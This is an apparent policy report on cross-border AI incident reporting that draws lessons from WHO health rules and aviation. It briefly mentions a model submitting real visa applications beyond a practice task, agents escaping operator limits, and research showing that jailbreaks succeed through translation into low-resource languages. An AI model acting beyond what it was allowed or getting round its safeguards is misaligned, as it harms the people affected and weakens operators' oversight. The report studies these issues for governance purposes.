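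The next day the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, it uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines its operator's limits on it, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and it calls on companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and identify the root cause.

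This threshold is much lower than California's. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly meet it. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website after a practice form failed to load, probably would too. If companies follow the guidance, American officials will learn about many failures that the state laws do not cover.

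Other countries would benefit less, because companies would share their reports with three American agencies, whose officials would decide what to pass on. The definition of a control incident also covers an agent that escapes its limits but leaves out events in which an outsider deliberately made the system misbehave, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write messages in Swahili. The task force plans to look at jailbreaks, which are successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but the deepfakes and scams that dominate the African records often don't need one.

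### Harms that developers' reports would miss

Developers have no usage records to search for open-weight models that people download and run themselves, which is the most obvious limit on their reports. Evidence of Boko Haram's reported use of AI to plan attacks, for example, could be uneven. OpenAI can look for the conversations on ChatGPT, and DeepSeek could do the same for its own app, but not for copies of its models running on somebody's laptop.

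Matias and Zhang add that regulators can learn little about AI agents from thresholds based on computing power. An agent's danger depends on how freely it can act, where people deploy it and which tools it can use. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the downloaded tools were meant to operate in unconstrained environments. The developer of the underlying model may know nothing about the tools that others build around it.

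Many harmful systems also come from local companies that no frontier AI law covers. A Kenyan lender's credit model, for example, is small and specialised and may have no connection to OpenAI or Google. Vietnam's law would require such a lender to report a serious incident, but the California and New York laws would not, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers only developers of very large models.

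Even when a local organisation uses a hosted model, the developer's records may not show the harm. Suppose a welfare ministry asks a model to rank applicants and then refuses those at the bottom. The developer sees the names and scores, but not that a clerk treated the scores as final or that a woman with a valid claim went without food. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice, the developer may have the audio but no record of the telephone call or the bank transfer. Some business customers also arrange for the developer to keep no record of their requests.

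An invented example shows how these limits combine. Suppose that hosted models cause 60% of the AI harms in a country, that developers detect 30% of those in their usage records, and that 1% of the detected harms are serious enough for a mandatory report. The developers' reports would then cover 0.18% of all the harms (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.01). Detecting every harm from hosted models would raise the share only to 0.6%, while removing the legal threshold instead would raise it to 18%.

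The true percentages are unknown, but few of the recorded incidents described earlier would pass the legal threshold. Neither the fake picture of an Egyptian actress nor the South Korean official's upload of committee members' photographs would. Bulgaria's automated disability reviews might count under Article 73 once it applies, if they breached someone's fundamental rights. Thresholds this high make sense for a law that aims to prevent catastrophes, but they make the resulting reports a poor guide to ordinary harm in any country.

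Lower thresholds would create more work for companies and regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, which companies could anonymise and combine. A developer could publish every three months how many dangerous replies it had found in each language. For a country with few recorded incidents, that would be far more useful than a confidential notice about one major failure. No single figure would be enough on its own to support a lawsuit against the developer.

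### The same model in different languages

One report may not be enough to warn every country, because tests suggest that a model's behavior varies by language. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English. For 79% of the requests, it complied with at least one translation into a language with little training text. Deng and colleagues found in the same year that the models they tested were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages as in widely used ones.

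Accuracy also varied by language. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored 85.5% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in English and 62% on a translation into Telugu, which more than 80 million people speak. A wrong answer about a drug dose may do as much damage as a failed safeguard. But weak language skills can also make a model less useful to a criminal, so a reply that counts as unsafe in a test won't always help someone do harm.

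These results come from old models, and the gaps may be much smaller now. Somewhat newer evidence comes from a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with results published in 2025. Participants from Asia, Europe, Australia, Canada and Kenya tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They found that the safeguards' strength varied with both the language and the type of harm. Tests of these two models can't show how today's leading commercial systems behave, but the exercise used human reviewers who knew the languages.

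It also found that automated judging, in which one model grades another's answers, was more reliable in some languages than in others. This is a serious problem for counting failures from usage records, because a company with billions of conversations has to search them with software.

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 English replies are dangerous and the company's software catches 90% of them, so it records nine. If 30 in every 10,000 Hausa replies are dangerous but the software catches only 30% of them, it also records nine. The company would conclude in good faith that its model was equally safe in both languages, although dangerous replies were three times as common in Hausa.

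Failures could therefore be most frequent, per conversation, in the languages where newspapers and developers are least likely to record them, though that wouldn't make them the most numerous. If Hausa accounted for 1% of conversations and the rest had the English failure rate, about 3% of the dangerous replies would be in Hausa. But a warning based on the English failures might be of little use to Hausa speakers, since the safeguards could be failing in different ways in Hausa. To find out, the company would have to pay Hausa speakers to read a random sample of Hausa conversations, including those its software had passed as safe.

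## How international health rules deal with unreported outbreaks

Since June 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations took effect, the WHO has been able to require governments to answer questions about disease outbreaks. No international body can do this for AI incidents. The earlier regulations covered a short list of diseases, and the WHO could not alert other countries to an outbreak until the affected government had confirmed it. After SARS, member states agreed in 2005 that the WHO could act on news reports and, if necessary, share them with other countries without the affected government's consent.

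### What governments must report

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and might need a coordinated response. Governments must always report cases of smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025).

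For most other events, officials assess whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two of these are true, the government must report the event. The prospect of restrictions gives governments a reason to hide an outbreak, but it is also one of the official criteria for reporting it.

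The 24-hour limit starts once officials have assessed the event, not when the first case occurs. They have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event, which is why *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes the duty as reporting within 72 hours of detection. Neither deadline helps if nobody notices the outbreak or a provincial office never reports it.

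The duty covers more than infections. By December 2011, the WHO had posted 24 events reported by the United States on its secure website for governments. Half involved influenza, but the others included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill.

### What the WHO can do with a rumour

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the Regulations with the latest changes marked. Article 9 lets WHO use reports from any source, such as a newspaper or a doctor's email, but it must consult the government concerned and seek verification before acting on them. WHO must also make the information available to member states and may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified", so a nurse who reports an outbreak can't count on staying anonymous.

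Under Article 9, governments should also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when an infected traveller or contaminated goods reveal a risk in another country.

Article 10 requires a government to answer a request for verification within 24 hours, even if only to acknowledge it, and to provide whatever public health information it has by then. The WHO must offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines, the WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.

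A government that reports an outbreak before the press does has a little more control over who learns of it. Under Article 11, the WHO normally can't make a government's own notification generally available to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found evidence that the outbreak is beyond the country's control. The article doesn't extend this protection to press rumours.

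Under Article 43, a country may go further than the WHO advises, but its measures must rest on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns away travellers or goods, or holds them for more than a day, it must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider, but can't make it lift the measure.

### How one rumour became a verified event

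The first reports of COVID-19 show the procedure at work.

| Date | What happened | Relevant article |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | ProMED posted a Chinese online report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | None, since ProMED is independent |
| 31 December | WHO staff found a public statement by Wuhan's health authority, and EIOS picked up the ProMED post | 5 (surveillance by the WHO) |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asked China to verify the reports | 9 and 10 |
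| 3 January | China reported 44 cases | 10 |
| 5 January | The WHO informed all governments and published the event | 11 |
| 30 January | The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency | 12 |

China took about two days to reply instead of one. Even so, the event went from rumour to official report within a week. For SARS, 76 days passed between the first Chinese-language reports that GPHIN picked up and China's report to the WHO.

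But a verified report could still mislead. The WHO's notice of 5 January passed on the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding of no evidence of significant spread between people. The WHO had no team in Wuhan that could check this. The WHO also advised against travel and trade restrictions on China, which dozens of countries later imposed.

### Whether outbreaks became public sooner

Kluberg and colleagues compared reporting lags before and after the new rules took effect in June 2007, using 347 outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. They found that an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day after the change. The daily chance that an outbreak became public rose by only 18%, with a plausible range from a 7% fall to a 49% rise. Discovery, which depends heavily on laboratories and trained staff, clearly got faster, but there is no clear evidence that disclosure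 did.

It is also doubtful that the Regulations caused the faster discovery. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other dividing years, they found the largest improvement for 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Governments may have started preparing early, or SARS and better technology may have mattered more. Extreme delays did become rarer, with outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public falling from an average of 2.4 a year before the change to 0.75 a year afterwards.

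Official confirmation remained slow. Over the whole period, the median outbreak became public after 32 days but took 49 days to appear in Disease Outbreak News, where the WHO reports events of international importance. News reports and local announcements therefore still gave about two and a half weeks' earlier notice.

Estimates of how often news reports reveal outbreaks before governments do depend on what researchers count. The WHO's early review credited GPHIN with picking up 56% of verified outbreaks first, and another WHO estimate put the share that informal sources identified first at 65%. Mondor and colleagues found that unofficial sources were the first to report 39% of outbreaks publicly. Their figure may be lower because they looked for whoever originally announced the outbreak. If a newspaper quoted a provincial health official, they would credit the official, while the WHO might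 first have learned of the outbreak from the newspaper.

The share of outbreaks first reported by unofficial sources fell only slightly after SARS, from 40% to 37%. But the lag fell by about 6% a year between 1996 and 2009 for outbreaks that governments announced first. The fall for unofficial sources was smaller and not statistically significant. Governments were evidently getting faster well before the new rules could have had much effect.

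None of these studies measures how often governments answer the WHO's requests within 24 hours. Outsiders would struggle to check, because the WHO and governments exchange most of these messages in private.

### Whether the power to publish changed behaviour

*Empowered by Information*, a working paper by Ge (2025), examines whether governments became more open once the WHO could share outbreak information without their consent. Hiding an outbreak achieves little if the WHO will tell other countries anyway. In the earlier inequality, this new power raises q, the chance that outsiders find out.

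In Ge's model, powerful countries respond to an outbreak with aid, bans or both. Once they know that it is severe, they choose

aid = (1 + α)/γ and bans = (1 − α)/λ

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much they share the affected country's losses, for example through trade. The terms γ and λ reflect what aid and bans cost them. The next table uses invented values (γ = 2 and λ = 1) and sets the damage from an outbreak without outside help at 100.

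| | Isolated country (α = 0.2) | Integrated country (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that aid prevents | 60 | 90 |
| Cost of bans | 80 | 20 |
| Total loss if others learn of the outbreak | 120 | 30 |
| Total loss if it stays secret | 100 | 100 |

The integrated country reports under either set of rules. The isolated country stays silent as long as the WHO needs its consent to speak about the outbreak. Once the WHO can speak without consent, the isolated country reports, because it would lose 120 and suffer some damage to its reputation if it stayed silent. But it is then worse off than under the old rules, when it could hide the outbreak and lose only 100.

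To test this, Ge collected 2,874 reports from the Disease Outbreak News and counted them by country and year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. A country counted as isolated if it voted very differently from the United States in the United Nations General Assembly. The regression has the form

log(1 + reports) = β₁ × isolation + β₂ × isolation × (2005 or later) + controls

If the theory is right, β₂ should be positive, because reporting should have risen more in isolated countries. It was positive in all eight versions, but ranged from 0.049, which was not statistically significant, to 0.357. For a country that would otherwise have one report a year, which is about average, each extra point of isolation would add between 0.10 and 0.86 reports a year after 2005, depending on the estimate. The paper lists no year effects for the versions with the larger estimates, so those estimates may partly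 reflect a general rise in reporting.

Two further results fit the theory. The increase was greater for diseases that pose a high risk to travellers, which are more likely to lead to border closures, than for vaccine-preventable diseases. It also appeared among countries isolated from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not among those isolated from China or Russia.

The outcome measure is a weak point because the WHO decides what appears in the Disease Outbreak News. After the reform, the WHO could publish reports without confirmation, so the count could have risen even if governments were no more cooperative. Ge still found the increase after removing reports that gave no sign of government cooperation.

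Ge treats 2005 as the start of the reform, although the rules took effect in 2007, because governments had already learned from SARS that the WHO might speak without their approval. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the legal change from the effect of SARS. The reform also applied to all countries at once, so Ge had no unaffected group and could only compare countries that had more to fear from publicity with those that had less.

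An earlier draft in *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2022) found that countries with weak political ties to the United States had fewer reports before the reform, and presented this as confirmation that they were hiding outbreaks. The 2025 version finds no significant difference before the reform. The later increase in reports is still consistent with the theory, but the paper no longer has direct evidence of earlier concealment. It makes it more plausible that an international body's power to publish can discourage concealment, but does not show how large the effect is.

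### Barriers that the WHO advised against

The Regulations have been less successful in restraining countries that respond to reports. In 2014, 44 states restricted travel from countries with Ebola against the WHO's advice, nearly as many as the 47 that imposed barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that 42 of the 44 began after the WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, and that almost half acted within two weeks of the declaration. After accounting for the number of cases, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times.

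The timing of the barriers does not match the severity of the epidemic. Doctors Without Borders had called the outbreak unprecedented in March, and by about 90 days after the declaration countries had stopped adding barriers, although the outbreak was still growing. Worsnop concludes that the declaration provoked some of the barriers. This is plausible, but the study covers only one outbreak, and doctors had confirmed the first case in mainland Europe just the day before the declaration. A second wave of barriers followed in October, after a nurse caught Ebola in Texas, so frightening news can have the same effect without a declaration.

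The WHO has the authority to publicise which states ignore its advice, but it did not do so in 2009 or 2014. Worsnop attributes this to the WHO's reliance on those states for money and cooperation. The United States, whose pork many countries had banned in 2009, warned them to lift the bans but apparently never punished any of them. A country harmed by health barriers can't use the Regulations to force the other side before a panel, as a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can under that body's rules. In *Disease Outbreak Disclosure and Trade in Goods*, Foster (2021) suggests a joint WHO–WTO inquiry into such trade bans, so that exporters have less to fear from disclosing an outbreak.

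### Influenza samples in exchange for vaccines

The Regulations give a country with an outbreak few guaranteed benefits in return for its cooperation. Indonesia objected to this in 2007. It had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and its laboratories, like those in other countries, sent virus samples to the WHO's influenza network, which passed them on to vaccine manufacturers. When Indonesia learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, it stopped sending samples. Its government argued that poor countries were giving away viruses and would then be unable to afford the vaccines made from them.

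Other governments protested that withholding samples put everyone at risk, since scientists need recent ones to see how a virus is changing. But it wasn't obvious that Indonesia had broken the rules. Article 6 requires a country to provide information about an outbreak, including laboratory results where possible, but does not mention samples.

After four years of negotiations, the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a vaccine manufacturer that wants them must sign a contract with the WHO. The manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use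 the sample-sharing network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year, which is half of its running costs.

These contracts are stronger than a promise of help, because the companies sign them before a pandemic begins. But they have not yet been tested in an influenza pandemic, when governments might block vaccine exports. They also reward a country for sharing a virus rather than for reporting an outbreak quickly. The subsidised meningitis vaccine in Africa was closer to a reward for reporting, since a country had to show its weekly case numbers to get it.

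### The 2024 amendments

Member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, after COVID-19, but kept the 24-hour deadlines. Under the amended text, the WHO "should" share information about a serious risk with other states when a government refuses its help, whereas the 2005 text said it "may". Governments also "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO informed about events that are still too unclear to require notification.

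Other amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The WHO must now work to remove barriers to fair access to medicines and vaccines during an emergency. Countries have to support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources", which allows them to do little.

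The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. As of April 2026, they applied to 182 of the 196 countries bound by the Regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. Four of the other 14 had a later start date, 19 September 2026, because they had refused an earlier amendment that shortened the timetable. Some countries that accepted the changes also had until that date to adjust their laws.

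The United States, which was then leaving the WHO, formally rejected the amendments in July 2025. The American health department's statement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), wrongly claimed that they would let the WHO order global lockdowns. The amended Regulations still define the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The WHO's director-general replied that the United States had helped to negotiate the changes, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats Is Based on Inaccuracies*. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments, according to *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* by C-Fam, an American campaign group.

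### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Israel, Iran, Poland and Russia. The United States had already left the negotiations. The agreement doesn't bind any country yet, because it can't open for signature until member states agree an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

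The annex would do for other dangerous pathogens roughly what the 2011 framework does for influenza. Talks began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. After another round in November, member states were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Negotiators had still not settled which pathogens to cover, and Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that one open question was whether to leave out influenza.

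The main dispute is over what countries should get in return for sharing pathogen samples and data. African governments want benefit-sharing to carry the same weight as access to pathogens. They propose that countries or regions keep control of samples and data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would have to accept the country's terms for using them and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said nobody wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

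Indonesia had bargaining power in 2007 because vaccine developers needed its physical samples. Now a company may be able to start work from a genetic sequence posted online. Pakistan acknowledges this argument but replies that finding a sequence is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. According to Cullinan, Pakistan also argued that "countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back".

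Under this approach, countries may hold back samples while they negotiate over them, as Indonesia did. A contract made in advance reduces that risk, but only if governments can agree on one. Until they do, a country that finds a new coronavirus can expect travel bans within days and has no guarantee of any vaccine.

### Dependence on the reporting government

The most serious objection to the Regulations is that the WHO still depends on the government of the country with the outbreak. The Regulations define verification as information that the government itself provides to confirm the status of an event. If the government denies that anything is wrong, the WHO cannot treat the event as verified, however well supported the rumour is. WHO experts also need permission to enter the country. China refused an on-site investigation during SARS, which left the WHO unsure how fast the disease was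 spreading, according to Ge.

The WHO's reliance on voluntary funding also gives its leaders good reason not to embarrass a member state, even when the rules allow it. Less than a fifth of its budget comes from fixed membership dues, and donors earmark most of the rest for particular purposes.

However, if a government disagrees with the WHO's director-general about whether an outbreak is an international emergency, they have 48 hours to reach agreement. After that, the director-general can take the question to a committee of experts and declare an emergency over the government's objection. The WHO can also act on evidence from elsewhere. In 2003 it issued its global alert about SARS after reports of sick hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi, without waiting for a full account from China.

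The WHO's power to publish may also work even if it is rarely used, as long as governments believe the WHO would use it. In the earlier inequality example, a government reports only if the chance of exposure is above 67%. If the WHO has an 80% chance of hearing about the outbreak from someone else and a 90% chance of then telling other states, the chance of exposure is 72%, and the government reports. If caution makes the WHO tell other states only half the time, the chance of exposure falls to 40%, and the government does not report.

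The change from "may" to "should" could make the WHO more willing to speak, but it doesn't help the WHO learn of outbreaks. That still depends on a journalist, a doctor or an infected traveller. In a closed country with few travellers and no independent press, the WHO may not learn of an outbreak through any of them, and it then has nothing to ask the government about.

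## Proposals for sharing AI incidents across borders, tested against the health record

Since AI has no counterpart to the WHO, several governments and organisations have proposed sharing incidents by agreement. The proposals range from a standard reporting form to talks on a UN framework. By early December 2026, only the OECD's work had produced any records, so nobody can judge the other proposals by results yet. Evidence from disease surveillance gives some idea of which features are worth having.

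### What governments have proposed

The OECD's common reporting framework, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal published in February 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries that use it can record similar failures in the same terms and still keep their own laws on who has to report. This makes reports easier to compare, but the framework doesn't oblige anyone to write one. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, AIM serves as a "reality check" on this work and started with media reports because many other incidents never become public. The planned public submissions would reach some of those. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, regards coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to develop for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

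On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway and other heads of government published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but does not specify who would report to whom. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

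Singapore's proposal of 28 October is more specific. Wong suggested a pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would find out what works before considering anything wider. AsiaOne reported that he wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead such work. Taking part would be voluntary, and any exchange should respect "legitimate security and commercial sensitivities", in EconoTimes' paraphrase. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, announced that experts from interested countries would continue the talks, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. No government appears to have announced since then that the pilot will start.

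Twelve days later, nine heads of state or government and nine AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says they see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones. On a cross-border system, they went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They were firmer about tests, agreeing to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test results. They promised no such repository for incidents. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and the complaint is fair at least on incident sharing.

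Governments could also share incident information through the existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes. Iradukunda proposes this, as well as sharing through agreements with individual institutes and the EU's AI Office. The Paris signatories mention the network only as a way to make evaluations more comparable. Its members have worked across languages before, in a ten-language test led by Singapore.

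The broadest but least developed proposal comes from the United Nations. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year and thought greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep the talks going.

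### Which countries are missing

The September call lists leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. AsiaOne reported 22 countries by late October. Five of the original 20 also signed the Paris Declaration on its first day, along with France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, so the two launch lists cover 24 countries. Neither list includes China, India or the United States, which together have about 39% of the world's people, or any Latin American country. Later signatures may have filled some of these gaps, since French President Emmanuel Macron said on 23 November that 18 leaders had signed the Paris text.

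Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. They are the only three of Africa's 54 states to have signed, and English is an official language in all of them. Signatures from Niger, Mozambique or Ethiopia would do more to fill the coverage gap, because English-speaking editors are less likely to come across news from those countries by other means.

The United States matters for a different reason: most of the leading developers are American. Under the reporting process the government is building, federal officials would decide what to tell other countries. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have gone further than their government by signing in Paris. The launch list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. Meta released a system for AI agents called Muse in September, and it quickly reached more than four million users,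 according to Matias and Zhang.

An arrangement without China would miss what Chinese developers and regulators know about some of the world's most widely downloaded open-weight models. Health rules that left out China would likewise have been of little use against SARS. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told a forum on China in September that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting even though they regulate AI differently (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). So far, the UN is the only one of these venues where China, the United States and every African state have a seat. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. At the General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in 2026, up from three in 2017 (Global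 Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

### Seven features that the health evidence speaks to

The next table compares the proposals on seven features. The second column gives a judgement of how well the health studies support each feature. "No" means the published plans do not include the feature, although negotiators could still add it. The network of institutes is not in the table because it has no incident-sharing plan of its own.

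| Feature | Health evidence | OECD | September call | Singapore pilot | Paris Declaration | UN proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of unofficial reports | Strong | Yes, from news; public submissions planned | No | Partly, from organisations that use AI | Partly, from whistleblowers | No |
| Protection of sources | Weak, mostly from surveys | Unclear | No | Secure exchange only | Yes | No |
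| Power to make governments answer | Mixed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reward for reporting | Moderate | No | No | No | No | No |
| Restraint on penalties | Moderate for the aim, but rules have failed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Local capacity | Fairly strong | No | In general terms | No | Help with evaluation methods | Yes, through a proposed fund |
| Many languages | Moderate | Unclear | No | No | No | For testing only |

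The health record most strongly supports a feature that the OECD has, the use of sources other than governments. Unofficial sources have given early warning of many outbreaks, and a system that accepts only what governments send would miss warnings of this kind. Singapore's pilot would go beyond official statistics by collecting what businesses and public bodies notice, but that information would still reach other countries through a government. Wong's published remarks do not mention journalists, charities or individual victims.

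The Paris signatories promise sources more protection than the WHO does. They commit to secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, so that they can speak without fear of legal or professional retaliation. However, the promise covers "systemic risks", so a nurse who reports that a hospital's triage software ignores patients who speak a minority language might not qualify. Epidemiologists often name fear of blame as a barrier to reporting, but nobody seems to have measured whether protecting people produces more reports.

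None of the proposals includes any of the next three features in the table. The September call mentions verification in connection with standards and capability thresholds, not reports of harm. It is hard to know how much the lack of a power to question governments will matter, because it isn't clear that the WHO's power to do so made governments disclose outbreaks faster.

The more serious omission seems to be a reward for reporting. Subsidised vaccine encouraged African countries to report meningitis, and a promise of repairs could do the same for AI incidents. If a country reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, the developer could promise to test and fix its Amharic answers within a set time. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it for every user at once, which is faster than shipping vaccine. The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has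 proposed could also pay for reporting, for instance by releasing part of a grant when a country publishes its incident figures. The fund would need to check some of the incidents, or it would encourage countries to inflate their figures.

Limiting penalties for reported incidents is harder, and one idea from Bridgetown could make companies less willing to report. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that small states should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier model in an emergency, and that the developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Both demands are reasonable for a state that cannot inspect the model, but a company that expects to lose a market if it admits a fault has the same reason to stay quiet as a country that expects a travel ban. Contracts could weaken that incentive by allowing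 the switch to be used only while the danger continues and by reducing the compensation owed by companies that report early. A promise not to overreact would not be enough, judging by how often governments have ignored the WHO's advice against bans.

The UN proposals do most for local capacity, though not always the kind that health studies support. Participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of graphics processors so that every country has a basic level of computing power. This would help universities build and test models, but it would do much less for a district office with too few staff to look into complaints. Epidemiologists named staff shortages more often than any other serious barrier to reporting outbreaks. A UN scientific panel also recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse in many of them, including African languages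 and Caribbean creoles. These tests can find weaknesses before anyone is hurt, but they don't record harm that has already happened.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The WHO's distinction between a rumour and a verified event would be much harder to draw for AI incidents. A laboratory can confirm cholera from a sample and another can repeat the test, but no such test exists for an AI incident. An investigator needs records of what the system received and produced. Running the system again may not reproduce the incident, because the company may have replaced the model and many models give different answers to the same question. Even with full records, it can be unclear whether the AI caused the harm.

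Countries also lack an agreed case definition, and even the AIID and the OECD classify near misses differently. If one country reported near misses to a shared system and another reported only deaths, the first country would look far more dangerous. Wong is right that the categories should be settled first. The OECD's definitions are a sensible starting point, but applying the 29 criteria still requires judgement about cause and harm.

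The largest difference is probably that AI companies hold the evidence. When the WHO questions a health ministry, the ministry can usually send someone to the hospital. If an international body asked the Lao government about a failure in ChatGPT, the government would have to ask OpenAI, which would have no obligation to Laos to reply. Fischer and Presta observe that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. OpenAI introduced a framework in September for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour in its models and published six reports with it, AsiaOne reported, but the company chose those six itself. Giving a new body the WHO's power over governments would therefore achieve little on its own. Someone would also need the power to question companies, as the EU's AI Office can, or to ask the government of the country where the developer is based.

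Purchasing contracts could supply some of this power without a treaty. Macron argued in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. Governments that buy AI together could also require the supplier to answer questions about an incident within a few days and to keep the relevant records. The WHO's influenza contracts with vaccine makers work in a similar way. Barbados has little bargaining power alone, but the Caribbean or West Africa as a whole has more. Such contracts wouldn't cover open-weight models that people download without buying anything.

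Disease spreads between countries, so each government has a selfish reason to want its neighbours to report. AI failures cross borders mainly when companies sell the same system in several countries or when an attacker in one country can reach victims in another. A fault in a Kenyan lender's own software does not spread to Uganda. The health evidence therefore applies best to globally sold models and cyberattacks, and least to the local systems that banks and ministries build for themselves, where other governments have less reason to reward reports.

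The WHO existed long before SARS, and almost every country already belonged to it. Governments still needed about four years each for the stronger rules after SARS and for the influenza framework. Developing an AI framework within a year would be far faster, even if China and the United States wanted one.

### How complete the aviation record is

Aviation, which Wong takes as his model, has much of what AI lacks. An annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention requires member states to set up an independent investigation authority, investigate accidents on their territory or delegate the work, and publish the final report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits their compliance.

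Even so, many final reports are missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a paper that airline, manufacturer and pilot associations submitted to ICAO's Assembly. That paper found published final reports for only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. The associations blamed a lack of capacity in some states and uneven compliance with the rules, though some of the later investigations may have been unfinished. The associations still knew about the other 43% of accidents, and a database can include an accident without its final report. But the missing reports would have explained why the accidents happened, which is what other countries can learn from.

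An airliner crash is hard to hide, and it leaves wreckage and usually a flight recorder. If a binding duty leads to a public explanation for only 57% of these crashes, a voluntary pilot scheme for AI failures will probably do worse. The scheme could still be worthwhile, because one good explanation can prevent many similar failures.

Aviation also has a system closer to what Wong describes. European law requires 65 authorities to send both mandatory and voluntary reports, written in the same coded terms, to a central repository that now holds about 2.3 million occurrences. So governments can exchange reports on a very large scale if the law requires it and the format is the same. But the public cannot see individual records, so citizens and journalists have to trust governments to act on what they learn.

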